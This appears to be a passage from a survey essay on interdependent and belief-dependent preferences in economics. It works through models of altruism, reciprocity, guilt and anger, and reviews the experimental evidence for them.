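One can avoid the circle by counting only the part of another person's utility that concerns himself. Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe (2023), in *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games*, do this for agents who split into groups and want to be with their friends. If an agent likes her own group equally well in two splits, she prefers the split that puts her friend with a friend of his. She counts how he rates his own group, but not his concern for how his friends rate theirs. This method always gives a definite answer, but if Ann counted Ben's utility this way, she would again regret his gift to his daughter.

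In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) report that the economist Paul Samuelson saw in 1981 how to go further. Ann could care about Ben's utility including his concern for others, then about his utility including his concern for others' concern, and so on without end. Samuelson didn't pursue the idea because each person's utility would still be a function of everyone's private satisfactions.

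### Two people

The simplest case bears him out. Let x1 and x2 be Ann's and Ben's payoffs, *a* the weight she puts on his utility, and *b* the weight he puts on hers:

U1 = x1 + a·U2

U2 = x2 + b·U1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U1 = x1 + a·x2 + ab·U1, and so

U1 = (x1 + a·x2)/(1 − ab)

Dividing by 1 − ab accounts for the feedback between Ann's and Ben's utilities. An extra dollar for Ann raises her utility by 1, which raises Ben's by *b*, which raises hers by a further *ab*, then by (ab)², and so on. If *a* and *b* are both 1/2, an extra dollar for Ann adds 1.33 to her utility in total, and an extra dollar for Ben adds 0.67 to hers.

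A dollar for Ben is still worth half as much to Ann as a dollar for herself, just as if she cared only about his payoff. The echo only rescales her utility, so her preferences stay the same. So if we watch Ann divide money with Ben, and money is all that either of them cares about apart from each other, we can't tell which kind of concern she has.

The calculation breaks down when the two care about each other too much. If both weights are 1, each person's utility must equal the other's plus a payoff of her own, which is impossible when both payoffs are positive. If both weights are 2, the formula gives U1 = −(x1 + 2·x2)/3, which implies that Ann and Ben each want both of them to be poorer, even though they like money and love each other. *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans* (Pearce 2008, first written in 1983) explains the problem. If Ann loses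 1, Ben's utility falls by 2, hers falls by a further 4, his by a further 8, and the drops keep growing. The equations have a solution, but Ann and Ben would never reach it by responding to each other.

Only the product of the weights matters. Ann can put a weight of 2 on Ben's utility if he puts only 1/4 on hers. Then *ab* = 1/2, and her utility is 2·x1 + 4·x2. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes the condition *ab* < 1 as a limit on reciprocal feeling. The condition allows one person's love to be arbitrarily strong if the other hates her, because *ab* is then negative. But with *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, the echoes in Ann's utility are −2, 4, −8 and so on, and a small mistake about each other's feelings would grow into ever larger swings. Ruling this out requires *ab* to lie between −1 and 1.

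### Three people and more

Now add Carol, and let each of the three put a weight of 0.25 on each of the others' utilities. Adding up the three equations shows that the utilities sum to twice the total payoff. Putting this back into Ann's equation gives

U1 = 1.2·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 0.4·x3

Ann now values a dollar of Ben's at 0.4/1.2, or a third of her own, although she puts a weight of only a quarter on his utility. This is because a dollar for Ben also pleases Carol, whom Ann cares about. With *n* people who all put the same weight *a* on each other's utility, the weight on another person's payoff relative to one's own is a/(1 − (n − 2)a). For two people, this relative weight is *a*. It approaches 1 as (n − 1)a approaches 1, so each person comes close to valuing everybody's money equally. If (n − 1)a reaches 1, the equations no longer have a unique solution.

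A nonpaternalist may also help or harm people she has no feelings about, because she takes on her friends' feelings toward them. If Ann puts a weight of 1/2 on Ben's utility, and Ben puts 1/2 on Carol's, then Ann values Carol's money at a quarter of her own. If Ben hates Carol and his weight is −1/2, Ann's weight on Carol's money is −1/4, and she will pay to make Carol poorer for Ben's sake. An experimenter who estimated only weights on payoffs would record altruism or spite toward Carol and miss the reason for it. The experimenter could look for the reason by telling Ann how Ben feels about Carol and checking whether Ann's choices changed.

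For any number of people, we can collect the weights in a table W, with a row for each person and zeros on the diagonal. The system and its solution are

U = x + W·U

U = (I − W)⁻¹·x = x + W·x + W²·x + …

where I is the identity matrix. The terms after the first are successive rounds of the echo, and the sum is finite only if they die out. They do if the sizes of each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1. This is stricter than necessary, because the units of utility are arbitrary. With weights of 2 and 1/4, Ann's row adds up to 2. If we measure her utility in units three times as large, the weights become 2/3 and 3/4, which are both below 1. It is enough that some choice of units does this for everyone, and if no weight is negative, it is also necessary.

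Mathematicians call this property of I − W a dominant diagonal. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) showed that it is the right tool for deciding when such systems give each person a unique utility function over allocations (who consumes what). He also worked out which different systems produce the same preferences, and extended the theory to infinitely many people, as is needed for a family line with no last generation. For example, suppose everyone in a line puts a weight of 0.3 on her child's utility and 0.3 on her parent's. Solving the system shows that she values her child's payoff at a third of her own and her grandchild's at a ninth, even though she puts no direct weight on her grandchild's utility.

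If the relationship isn't linear, there may be more than one solution. Vásquez and Weretka (2020), in *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, study players who catch each other's moods. Ray and Vohra take an example from that paper in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1 in otherwise identical situations. This is awkward for the standard account, since a function over outcomes can't assign two numbers to one outcome. But the solution at 0 is unstable. If one person's utility rises to 0.01, the other's becomes 0.1, then the first's becomes 0.32, and both climb toward 1.

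### Why love and hate can be efficient

Ray and Vohra studied games between people with interdependent utilities. They proved that in what they call a game of love and hate, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing her own action while the others keep theirs. An outcome is Pareto optimal if the players could not, even by acting together, make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium but not Pareto optimal.

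In such a game, each player's utility must depend only on her own action and on the others' utilities. Every combination of actions must give exactly one set of utilities, all finite, and this must remain true when we hold some players' utilities fixed. Small changes in one player's utility must not cause jumps in another's. A player may love some people and hate others, and may even love someone when he is miserable and hate him when he is happy.

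The linear case shows why this works. Suppose Ann and Ben live in different cities and each chooses a job. Her enjoyment *f* depends only on her job and his enjoyment *g* only on his, so her utility is (f + a·g)/(1 − ab). If ab < 1, each should take the job he or she likes best, which is also best for the other if they love each other. But if they hate each other, with both weights at −1/2, each would accept a worse job only if the other lost more than twice as much enjoyment, so no deal can satisfy both.

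More generally, when a player has chosen her best action, a small change in it leaves her own utility unchanged. Her action affects the others only through her utility, so theirs don't change either. This is only a sketch. Ray and Vohra instead prove a slightly stronger claim by induction on the number of players. If the claim failed for some group, it would also fail for a smaller one, and it can't fail for a single player. As part of the proof, they show that a player can decide as if everyone else's utility were fixed, because any change that helps her under that assumption also helps her after all the utilities adjust.

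The no-explosion condition is essential. In an example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy whiskey and subtract twice the other's utility from their own. Because the product of the weights is 4, solving for the two utilities reverses the expected signs, and each man's utility falls when he drinks and rises when his enemy drinks. Both therefore abstain, although each would be better off if both drank.

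Heifetz and colleagues reached the same conclusion under a different condition. If everyone's utilities change by arbitrary amounts and each person then recalculates hers from the others', the recalculated utility must fall short of the change for at least one person. In matrix terms, I − W must have a positive determinant for the whole group and for every smaller group within it. For two people, this means ab < 1, so it covers the case with weights of 2 and 1/4, which Ray and Vohra's theorem doesn't. But Heifetz and colleagues assume smooth utility functions and continuously variable actions, while Ray and Vohra allow any set of actions.

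Few social situations meet these conditions, and Ray and Vohra don't claim otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player suffers because of what the other does, regardless of how he feels about it. Ray and Vohra show that one can still rewrite the dilemma so that each player's utility depends on her own action and the other's utility, but only with functions that explode, have several solutions or jump. In one version, a defector's utility falls to 0 as the other player's rises to 3, then jumps to 3 as soon as the other's exceeds 3, which is unlike any recognisable feeling toward another person.

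### When people can affect each other directly

The theorem also excludes gifts, since a gift changes what the other person has. As Heifetz and colleagues note, Kenneth Arrow found in 1981 that voluntary giving among three people can be inefficient. Suppose Ann and Ben each put a weight of 0.3 on Carol's utility, and with each gift the giver loses 1 and Carol gains 2. If Ann gives alone, she loses 1 and gains only 0.6 through Carol, so she doesn't give, and neither does Ben. But if both gave, Carol would gain 4, which is worth 1.2 to each of them, so each would be better off by 0.2.

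Pearce considered a different case, in which successive generations eat from the same cake. Each generation decides how much to eat, knowing what later ones will do with the rest. He assumed that the generations sympathise with each other, but only enough to keep the utilities well behaved. He found that the resulting plan is still inefficient. The three-person weights from before show how this can happen. Let Ann eat first, then Ben, with Carol getting what is left, and let each person's enjoyment be the square root of the share eaten.

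| | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share when each decides in turn | 84.9% | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| Utility | 1.30 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Share under another plan | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Utility | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

All three prefer the second plan, but they can't carry it out. Ann weighs Ben's and Carol's enjoyment equally, while Ben counts his own three times as much as Carol's. If Ann left 20% of the cake, Ben would eat nine tenths of what she left, and she would be worse off than if she had eaten more herself. Heifetz and colleagues argue that Pearce's result doesn't contradict the efficiency theorem, because what one generation eats limits what the next can eat.

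Heifetz and colleagues find the same problem in a market by varying Bergstrom's example of Romeo, Juliet and spaghetti. Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet's utility, and she puts 1/4 on his. Each starts with one portion and can buy or sell spaghetti but not give it away. At the market price they keep what they have, and their utilities are 6 and 2.5. If Romeo had 0.3 portions and Juliet 1.7, their utilities would be about 6.3 and 2.9. In this example, the market outcome is efficient if each weight is below 1, not just their product. They left open the general condition for such economies.

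So far, sympathy has only failed to prevent a loss, but it can also cause one. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show that altruists can face coordination problems that selfish people would not have. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to stay at home together or go to a party, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other stays | Other goes |
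|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3, 3 | 2.5, 0 |
| Go | 0, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Two selfish people stay at home, because staying is better for each whatever the other does. Now let each put a weight of 1/2 on the other's utility. We can leave out the echo, since it only multiplies everything by 4/3. If Ann expects Ben to go to the party, staying gives her 2.5 and going gives her 2 + 1 = 3, so she goes to keep him company. Ben reasons the same way, so they can both end up at a party neither wanted to attend, and neither can do better by changing plans alone. Staying at home is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both, but each has to trust the other to stay. Both going is an equilibrium for any weight above 1/4.

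The essay's other result needs no confusion about what anyone will do. It shows that people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can produce a lower total than selfish people. Take a son who either saves his money or spends it all, and a mother who can then rescue him:

| | Son | Mother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He saves | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| He spends and she refuses to help | 1 | 10 | 11 |
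| He spends and she helps | 8 | 7 | 15 |

A selfish mother would refuse to help her son if he spent his money, so a selfish son saves. If each puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's utility, she prefers to help (7 + 4 against 10 + 0.5). Knowing this, he prefers to spend (8 + 3.5 against 6 + 5), and the total payoff falls from 16 to 15. This happens for any shared weight between 3/7 and 2/3. Below 3/7, he saves because she wouldn't help him. Above 2/3, he saves because he gives her loss from helping more weight than his own gain from spending.

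## Emotions and intentions: utility that depends on beliefs

If Ann and Ben each care about the other's happiness, we can usually solve the equations for their utilities and find that Ann ranks outcomes by everyone's payoffs. Guilt, gratitude and anger are harder to treat this way. A worker may be furious about a raise of $100 if her boss had led her to expect $500, but delighted with it if she expected nothing. She may also forgive a colleague who cost her the raise by accident, but not one who did it on purpose. Some game theorists hold that a utility function can still describe such people, but only if its inputs include what people believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) survey their models based on this idea in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*.

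### Guilt and other people's expectations

Their first example is a traveller, Tipper, who takes a taxi from a foreign airport and feels guilty if she lets the driver down. If she has *M* in her wallet, tips *t*, and the driver expects *τ* (tau), her utility is

u = (M − t) − θ·max(τ − t, 0)

where θ (theta) measures how much she minds each dollar of his disappointment. Suppose she has 20, he expects 5, and θ is 2.

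| Tip | Money kept | Guilt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

She tips 5. If he expected 8, she would tip 8, even though the money and her character would be the same. If θ were below 1, she would tip nothing, because each extra dollar for the driver would reduce her guilt by less than a dollar's worth.

Tipper has to guess what the driver expects. With a θ of 2, an extra dollar costs her 1 and saves her 2 if he expects more than she is giving, so she should keep raising the tip as long as she thinks he probably expects more. This holds even if his expectation is unreasonable. If she thinks he probably expects all 20, she should give him all 20. Battigalli and Dufwenberg concede that a real traveller might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

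Guilt has more interesting effects when the other person also has a decision to make, as in a trust game. Ann can either end the game with 5 for each player or trust Ben. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 10 each, or grab 14 and leave her with nothing. If she expected to get *e*, grabbing gives him a utility of 14 − θe, so he shares when θe is above 4. With a θ of 0.5, he shares if she was sure he would share, but grabs if she expected only 5.

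Ben can also infer her expectations from her decision to trust him. She gave up a certain 5, so she presumably expected at least 5, and anyone with a θ above 0.8 should share. This assumes that she trusted him on purpose. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) separates a player's plan from her action, so Ben may also think she trusted him by mistake. If he shares, he never feels guilty, so an experimenter looking for signs of guilt in him would miss the reason for his choice.

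John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out the general theory of such games in 1989. In equilibrium, each player does the best she can given her beliefs, and everyone's beliefs are correct, including those about other people's beliefs. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) presents software that finds these equilibria and tries it on an example from the 1989 paper. An author submits a proposal, which goes at random to one of two referees. The first always rejects. The second likes confident authors and prefers to accept if he thinks the author puts her chances above 1/6. In one equilibrium he always accepts, so she correctly puts her chances at 1/2 and he prefers to accept. In another he never accepts, so she expects rejection and he prefers to reject. In a third he accepts a third of the time, which makes her chances exactly 1/6. The author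 is worst off when the second referee always accepts, because the first may still get her proposal and her confidence makes a rejection more painful.

### Returning kindness and unkindness

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, no fixed weight on the other player's payoff could make someone cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) gave the first general model of people who behave this way. In the model, people want to help those who intend to help them and hurt those who intend to hurt them.

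To find how kind a player is, Rabin takes the payoff she thinks she is giving the other player and subtracts an "equitable" payoff, which is halfway between the most and the least she could give him without waste. (An option is wasteful if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.) He then divides by the difference between the best and worst payoffs she could give him. The result lies between −1 and 1/2. Her utility is

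u = own payoff + (his kindness to her) × (1 + her kindness to him)

If he is unkind, she gains by being unkind in return, although she would have been happier if he had treated her well.

In Rabin's main example, two people each choose between going to the opera and going to a boxing match. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2*X* and the second gets *X*. If both go to the boxing, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different events, both get nothing. Going to the boxing together is an equilibrium for any *X*. But if *X* is below 1, there is also a hostile equilibrium in which the first person goes to the opera and the second to the boxing. Each knows where the other is going and stays away out of spite. With *X* at 0.5, the first person believes that the second is giving up 0.5 to deny him 1, which counts as a kindness of −1. Going to the boxing would give him a utility of 0.5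 − 1 = −0.5. Going to the opera gives him 0, because his own unkindness cancels hers.

Rabin proves that we can't get the same result by assigning different utilities to the four combinations of actions. The second player goes to the boxing in both equilibria, but the first strictly prefers to join her in the friendly one and to go to the opera in the hostile one. With her action the same, his utility for boxing would have to be both higher and lower than his utility for opera. The difference is his belief about what she expected him to do, and hence about why she went. This is the clearest argument for including beliefs in the utility function, because it rules out every function of actions or payoffs alone.

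Rabin's model also makes mutual cooperation and mutual defection both equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma, provided the stakes are small. If the second player is forced to cooperate, the first defects, because her cooperation wasn't a choice and so gives him no kindness to return. As the stakes grow, material payoffs outweigh kindness, which is bounded. Rabin also proved that no game guarantees that the players will part with good feelings.

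His model treats players as if they chose their whole strategies at once. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it therefore allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates even after a defection. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, require players to reconsider each other's kindness after every move. They also measure kindness in plain money, without dividing by a range, and write utility as

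u = own payoff + θ × (own kindness) × (other's kindness)

In their version of the dilemma, the second player always defects if the first player defects. If he cooperates, she cooperates when θ is above 1 and defects when it is below 1/2. Between those values, she cooperates only some of the time, because the more certain he is that she will repay him, the less generous his cooperation looks.

### When no fixed plan is stable

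A game in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey makes the same difficulty easier to see. Ann can stay put, which leaves Ben with 5, or reach out to him. If she reaches out, he can take, which gives him 9 and her 1, or give, which gives him 1 and her 9. Let *p* be the probability she puts on his taking. Reaching out gives him 1 + 8p on average in her eyes, and halfway between that and 5 is 3 + 4p, so her kindness is 4p − 2. His kindness is −4 if he takes and 4 if he gives. With a θ of 1, his utilities are as follows:

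| What Ann expects | Her kindness | Ben's utility if he takes | Ben's utility if he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| He will certainly take | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| He will take with probability 3/4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| He will certainly give | −2 | 17 | −7 |

Suppose Ben plans to take and Ann knows it. Then she reached out knowing that he would benefit, which was kind, so he wants to give. But if he plans to give and she knows it, she reached out at his expense, so he wants to take. Ben would therefore abandon either plan if Ann knew about it. An ordinary game in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move always has an equilibrium in fixed plans, and the last player to move only has to compare outcomes. Here Ben moves last, but his choice also depends on what Ann believed when she reached out.

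Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger proved that an equilibrium always exists if players can randomise. In the equilibrium here, Ben takes with probability 3/4. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to interpret such probabilities as shares of a population, so that three quarters of the people in Ben's position take and a quarter give. This is more believable than one person deciding at random how grateful to be.

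### What counts as kind

The results depend on how one defines the equitable payoff. In an ultimatum game where the proposer either splits the money 5 each or keeps 9 and offers 1, the greedy offer has a kindness of −2 if he is sure that the responder will accept. Suppose he also has a third option, a bomb that gives each player −100. If the bomb counts as the least he could have given her, the greedy offer has a kindness of 48.5, which implausibly makes it kind just because he didn't use the bomb.

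Both theories avoid this by ignoring wasteful options, but they define waste differently. Rabin ignores an option if it is wasteful given what the other player will do. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger ignore it only if another strategy is at least as good for everyone whatever the others do. In the trust game, suppose Ann is sure that Ben will share. Refusing to trust him would leave both with 5 instead of 10, so it doesn't count on Rabin's definition. Trusting is then her only option, so her kindness is 0 and Ben has no reason to share. Certain trust and certain sharing therefore can't be an equilibrium, which is awkward for a theory of reciprocity. On Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition, refusing does count, because Ann would be better off refusing if Ben grabbed. Her kindness is then 2.5, and Ben shares if θ is above 0.16.

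In 2019, the economists Andrea Isoni and Robert Sugden argued that the problem is explaining trust by kindness at all, because people who trust each other usually expect both sides to benefit. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger defended their approach the same year. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition gives the intuitive answer in the trust game, but it does so by giving Ann credit for a risk she doesn't think she is taking, so Isoni and Sugden seem to have found a weakness.

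### Frustration and anger

Reciprocity theories don't use anger to explain why a responder might reject a greedy offer. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith modelled anger separately in 2019. They define a player's frustration as the payoff she expected at the start minus the best she can still get, or zero if that difference is negative. In the simplest version, a frustrated player's utility is her own payoff minus the product of a parameter θ, her frustration and the other player's payoff.

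Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game thinks offers of 5 and 1 are equally likely and plans to accept either. She expects 3 on average, so the greedy offer of 1 frustrates her by 2. Accepting it gives her a utility of 1 − 18θ, so she rejects it if θ is above 1/18. If she had instead planned to reject the greedy offer, she would have expected only 2.5, her frustration would be 1.5, and she would reject only if θ is above 2/27. When θ is between these two values, she won't follow either plan, because she gets angry enough to reject only if she had planned to accept.

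In the anger model, someone who was certain that a greedy offer was coming feels no frustration and takes the money. Inequality aversion predicts the same response whatever she expected. The theories also differ on whether it matters when she decides. Experimenters often ask responders to commit in advance to accepting or rejecting each possible offer. This should make no difference to someone who dislikes inequality, but someone who only imagines a greedy offer may not get angry. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that Chiara Aina and colleagues found more rejections when responders reacted to an actual offer, as the anger model predicts.

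Whom an angry player punishes also depends on whether and how she assigns blame. In one example, Penny can punish Abe, Ben or Don, and gives up the least by punishing Don. If she lashes out indiscriminately, she punishes Don, who had no choice in the matter. If she blames people who could have prevented her loss, she punishes Ben, whose choice contributed to it, though he couldn't have known it would. If she blames only people with bad intentions, she punishes Abe. Only blaming intentions requires her to think about what others believed.

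In reciprocity theories, a proposer may make a greedy offer that he knows the responder will reject, because he resents her for planning to reject it. Fehr and Charness ask why he should see her rejection as hostile when it is an understandable response to his own offer. The anger model also avoids this odd prediction, because nothing has frustrated the proposer when he makes the offer.

### What people learn at the end

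In an ordinary game, what the players find out after the last move doesn't matter, but it can matter a great deal to someone who cares what others think. In an experiment by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, people rolled a die in private and reported the number. Their pay was proportional to the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model in which a person's utility is the money she receives minus θ times the amount by which an observer thinks she overstated her roll. If observers expected everyone to be honest, she could report a five without arousing suspicion, so honesty is not an equilibrium. If observers expected everyone to report a five, they would assume an average overstatement of 2.5. Reporting a five would then be worth 5 − 2.5θ, and anyone with a θ above 2 would do better to report a six, which pays nothing. In equilibrium,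 people with a high θ must therefore lie to some extent, but not all claim the maximum. In the experiment, 35% reported a five and 25% a four, compared with the 16.7% expected for each if everyone were honest.

If the observer also sees the die, the model predicts honesty when θ is above 1 and the maximum lie when θ is below 1. Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel gave observers this information in 2018, and behaviour moved toward either honesty or the maximum lie. The choices and payments were the same, so a function of payments alone can't explain the shift.

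### Experiments on reciprocity

The simplest way to test whether intentions matter is to keep an outcome fixed and change what the other person could have done instead. Fehr and Charness describe an ultimatum experiment by Armin Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which the proposer could keep 8 and offer 2. When he could have split the money equally instead, 44% of responders rejected the unequal offer, compared with 18% when he had no other option. Payoffs alone can't explain the difference, though some people apparently reject an unequal division even when nobody chose it.

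In 2002, Theo Offerman compared how people respond to deliberate and random choices. A first move either helped or hurt the responder, who could then pay 1 to raise or lower the first mover's payoff by 4. After a hurtful move, 83.3% of responders retaliated if the first mover had chosen it, but only 16.7% did if a random device had. After a helpful move, 75% rewarded the first mover if they had chosen it and 50% did if a random device had, but with only 12 observations this difference was not statistically significant. Gary Charness found a similar asymmetry in experiments where workers chose how much effort to make. They made less effort for a low wage if the employer had set it than if chance had, but for high wages it made little difference.

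Outside the laboratory, unkindness also has a stronger effect than kindness. Gneezy and John List hired people for six hours at $12 or less an hour and surprised some with $20 an hour. The overpaid workers produced 27% more in the first 90 minutes and 11% more in the next 90, but only 1% to 2% more after lunch. Sebastian Kube, Michel Maréchal and Clemens Puppe advertised a job at a projected €15 an hour. When they paid €10, output fell by 21% and stayed down, but when they paid €20, it hardly changed. In another of their experiments, a surprise bonus of €7 raised output by 5%, while a thermos bottle worth €7 raised it by about 25%.

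The thermos result is hard to explain if the worker cares only about how much she receives, but easy to explain if she cares what the employer meant by it. Still, Fehr and Charness complain that researchers seldom ask participants which acts they found kind. If workers took the $20 for a mistake, or thought that $12 was already fair, the theory doesn't predict extra effort. This defence is reasonable, but it would also explain away almost any negative result until researchers measure perceived kindness separately. Alain Cohn, Fehr and Lorenz Goette did so in 2015 and found that higher pay increased effort among workers who thought the raise made their pay fairer and who had behaved reciprocally in a separate experiment.

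Intentions may also matter less than the distribution of money. Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest estimated the strength of both motives in a representative Dutch sample and found that inequality aversion was generally stronger. In 1998, Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found no positive reciprocity and little negative reciprocity. Fehr and Charness object that participants in the 1998 study had to infer each other's intentions from tables with twelve cells, which even a researcher might find hard to read.

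### Experiments on guilt

To test for guilt, an experimenter needs to know what one person thinks another expects. In 2000, Martin Dufwenberg and Gneezy asked players about these beliefs directly. In their game, one player finds a wallet and may keep the money in it or return it to the owner, who then has 20 to divide between them. Finders guessed how much owners would give them, and owners guessed what the finders who returned the wallet had guessed. Owners who thought finders expected more gave more.

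Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used the trust game from earlier, but if Ben shared, Ann received 12 with a probability of 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If she received nothing, she therefore couldn't be sure that he had grabbed. Ben could first send her a message. When he promised to share, 79% of the players in Ann's position trusted and 79% of those in Ben's shared. Without a promise, 37% trusted and 33% shared. Players who shared thought, on average, that the other player saw a 66.7% chance that they would share, compared with 42.7% for those who grabbed.

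These beliefs may be an effect of the choice instead of a cause. A person who has decided to share may assume that most people would, and that others therefore expect it. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by asking the first player what she expected and telling the second player her answer. The first player did not know that her answer would be passed on. They found no sign that higher expectations led to more generous choices. Other experiments that disclosed expectations did find such an effect, and Fehr and Charness call the evidence mixed. The method also has problems, because the second player may take the disclosed expectation as a sign of what people consider normal, and he may wonder what else the experimenter is hiding.

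Christoph Vanberg (2008) proposed that people keep promises because they feel bound by them, regardless of what others expect. In his experiment, some players who had made a promise were switched to a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. Only the players who had made the promise knew about the switch. The new partner's expectations should still have made these players feel guilty, even though they had not promised that partner anything. Vanberg's results suggested that having made the promise mattered in itself.

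The most informative experiment is by Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017), who varied the first player's expectations at random. After the first player trusted, a random draw set the probability that the second player would be able to share at either 5/6 or 1/6. Both players saw the result, so the first player expected more when the probability was 5/6, and the second player knew it. Second players who were then able to share did so more often after the 5/6 draw, but only if they had made a promise. This is evidence against the taxi formula, which counts any expectation, even one that Tipper did nothing to encourage in the driver. It suggests that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations that they themselves encouraged. Fehr and Charness likewise see guilt and promise-keeping as complementary.

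Asking people for their beliefs has other difficulties too. The answers may depend on whether the question comes before or after the choice, and people can find payments for accuracy hard to understand. Some economists object to the practice because they think only choices are observable and beliefs are just part of a way of representing choices. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this view would also make introspection and ordinary conversation meaningless. Their reply is a persuasive reason to ask people about their beliefs, but not to trust every answer.

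### Whether emotions are things people value

All these models treat an emotion as something a player weighs when she compares her options. The social theorist Jon Elster thought this missed much of what emotions do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg cite his 1998 article approvingly for the view that economists had neglected emotions and that beliefs trigger them. But in the same article, Elster objected to treating guilt as just another cost. If it were, someone tempted to steal a library book should welcome a free pill that removed the guilt. Elster thought a person who would feel guilty about the theft would also feel guilty about taking the pill.

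In the first example, Tipper reaches a utility of 15 with her guilt and would reach 20 without it, so she should pay up to 5 for the pill. Battigalli and Dufwenberg mention another reading of the formula that answers this objection. The second term may represent her dislike of the driver's disappointment, rather than an unpleasant feeling that it causes in her. The pill would not reduce his disappointment, so she would have no use for it.

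The economist George Loewenstein raised a different problem in 1996, when he argued that strong states such as rage, hunger and craving can drive people to act against what they recognise as their own interests, and that people in a calm state underestimate this. An angry responder may reject money, regret it within the hour, and be surprised that she did it. It would be strange to say that she briefly valued the proposer's loss and then changed her mind about what was good for her.

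*The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence that feelings and choices can depend on different things. Participants played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer character that they thought was another person. The character played either generously or exploitatively, and showed either cooperative or competitive facial expressions. Participants' reported feelings about each round's result depended mainly on the character's expressions, while their choices depended mainly on how it had played. This counts against a simple model in which feelings determine choices. But in a repeated game, even a player without feelings would consider how her partner had played, so the experiment doesn't show that feelings had no effect.

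In his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*, Robert Frank argued that emotions help people by committing them to acts they would otherwise have reason to avoid. In the trust game, Ann won't trust Ben if she can see that he is incapable of guilt, and he ends up with 5. If she can see that guilt would stop him from grabbing, she trusts him and he ends up with 10. A reputation for anger can protect a person in a similar way, because nobody wants to cheat someone who will take revenge whatever the consequences. For this to work, others must be able to recognise the emotion. It must also be hard to fake, or a Ben who only looked honest would win Ann's trust, grab, and get 14. Finally, the emotion must last, because Ann would have no reason to trust Ben if he could switch off his guilt once she had trusted him.

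Frank's account is compatible with a guilt term in the utility function, since it explains why people might have developed one. Elster's and Loewenstein's objections are more serious, and modellers have replied by distinguishing two kinds of utility. For Battigalli and colleagues, "experience utility" is what a player gets out of the result, including feelings such as guilt. "Decision utility" adds a distortion for impulses such as the urge to punish. In the ultimatum example, accepting the greedy offer gives the responder an experience utility of 1, and rejecting it gives her 0. With a θ of 0.1 and a frustration of 2, the distortion is −1.8, so accepting has a decision utility of −0.8 and she rejects. The model can therefore represent her as acting on her anger without implying that she was better off for it.

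This partly answers Loewenstein, but some of the models can no longer describe a player with a single utility function over how the game ends and what people believe. The guilt model does use the same function throughout the game. In the anger and reciprocity models, a player's utility has to be recalculated whenever she moves, because her frustration or her view of the other player may have changed. She still maximises her utility at each move, but she may not want to carry out the plan that looked best at the start.

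### Games with intentions

Some methods try to keep ordinary game theory by turning beliefs into choices. Van Kolpin proposed in the early 1990s to treat a player's beliefs as something she chooses, as part of her strategy. Another method turns a passive observer into a player who reports what he thinks and earns more for an accurate report. Others can then care about his report instead of his belief. Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that this sometimes gives the right predictions, but object that it describes a situation that doesn't exist, since the taxi driver doesn't actually report his beliefs. They add that nobody has shown how to convert every interesting case.

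*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) shows that standard Bayesian games can represent some belief-dependent feelings but not all. They can represent some because players may be uncertain about facts and about what others know. Suppose a teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question that he can't answer. A correct guess is worth 5 to him and passing is worth −2. A wrong guess is worth −5 if his classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if she does, because he is embarrassed. Guessing is therefore worth 0 on average if she doesn't know and −5 if she does, so he guesses only if he thinks she doesn't know.

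Now suppose he wants to surprise her by doing whatever she doesn't expect. The standard framework can't represent this because it includes her beliefs about the facts and about other players' beliefs, but not about what he will do. Bjorndahl and colleagues solve the problem by giving each player both an intended action and an actual one. The intention is one of the facts that others can have beliefs about, so his utility can depend on whether his action matches what she thought he intended. In equilibrium, everybody does what they intended. The psychological games of 1989 fit into this new framework, and their equilibria correspond to a special class of its equilibria. Some games with intentions have no equilibrium, such as those where a player enjoys only departing from her own intentions.

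## Motives said not to be preferences: commitment and team reasoning

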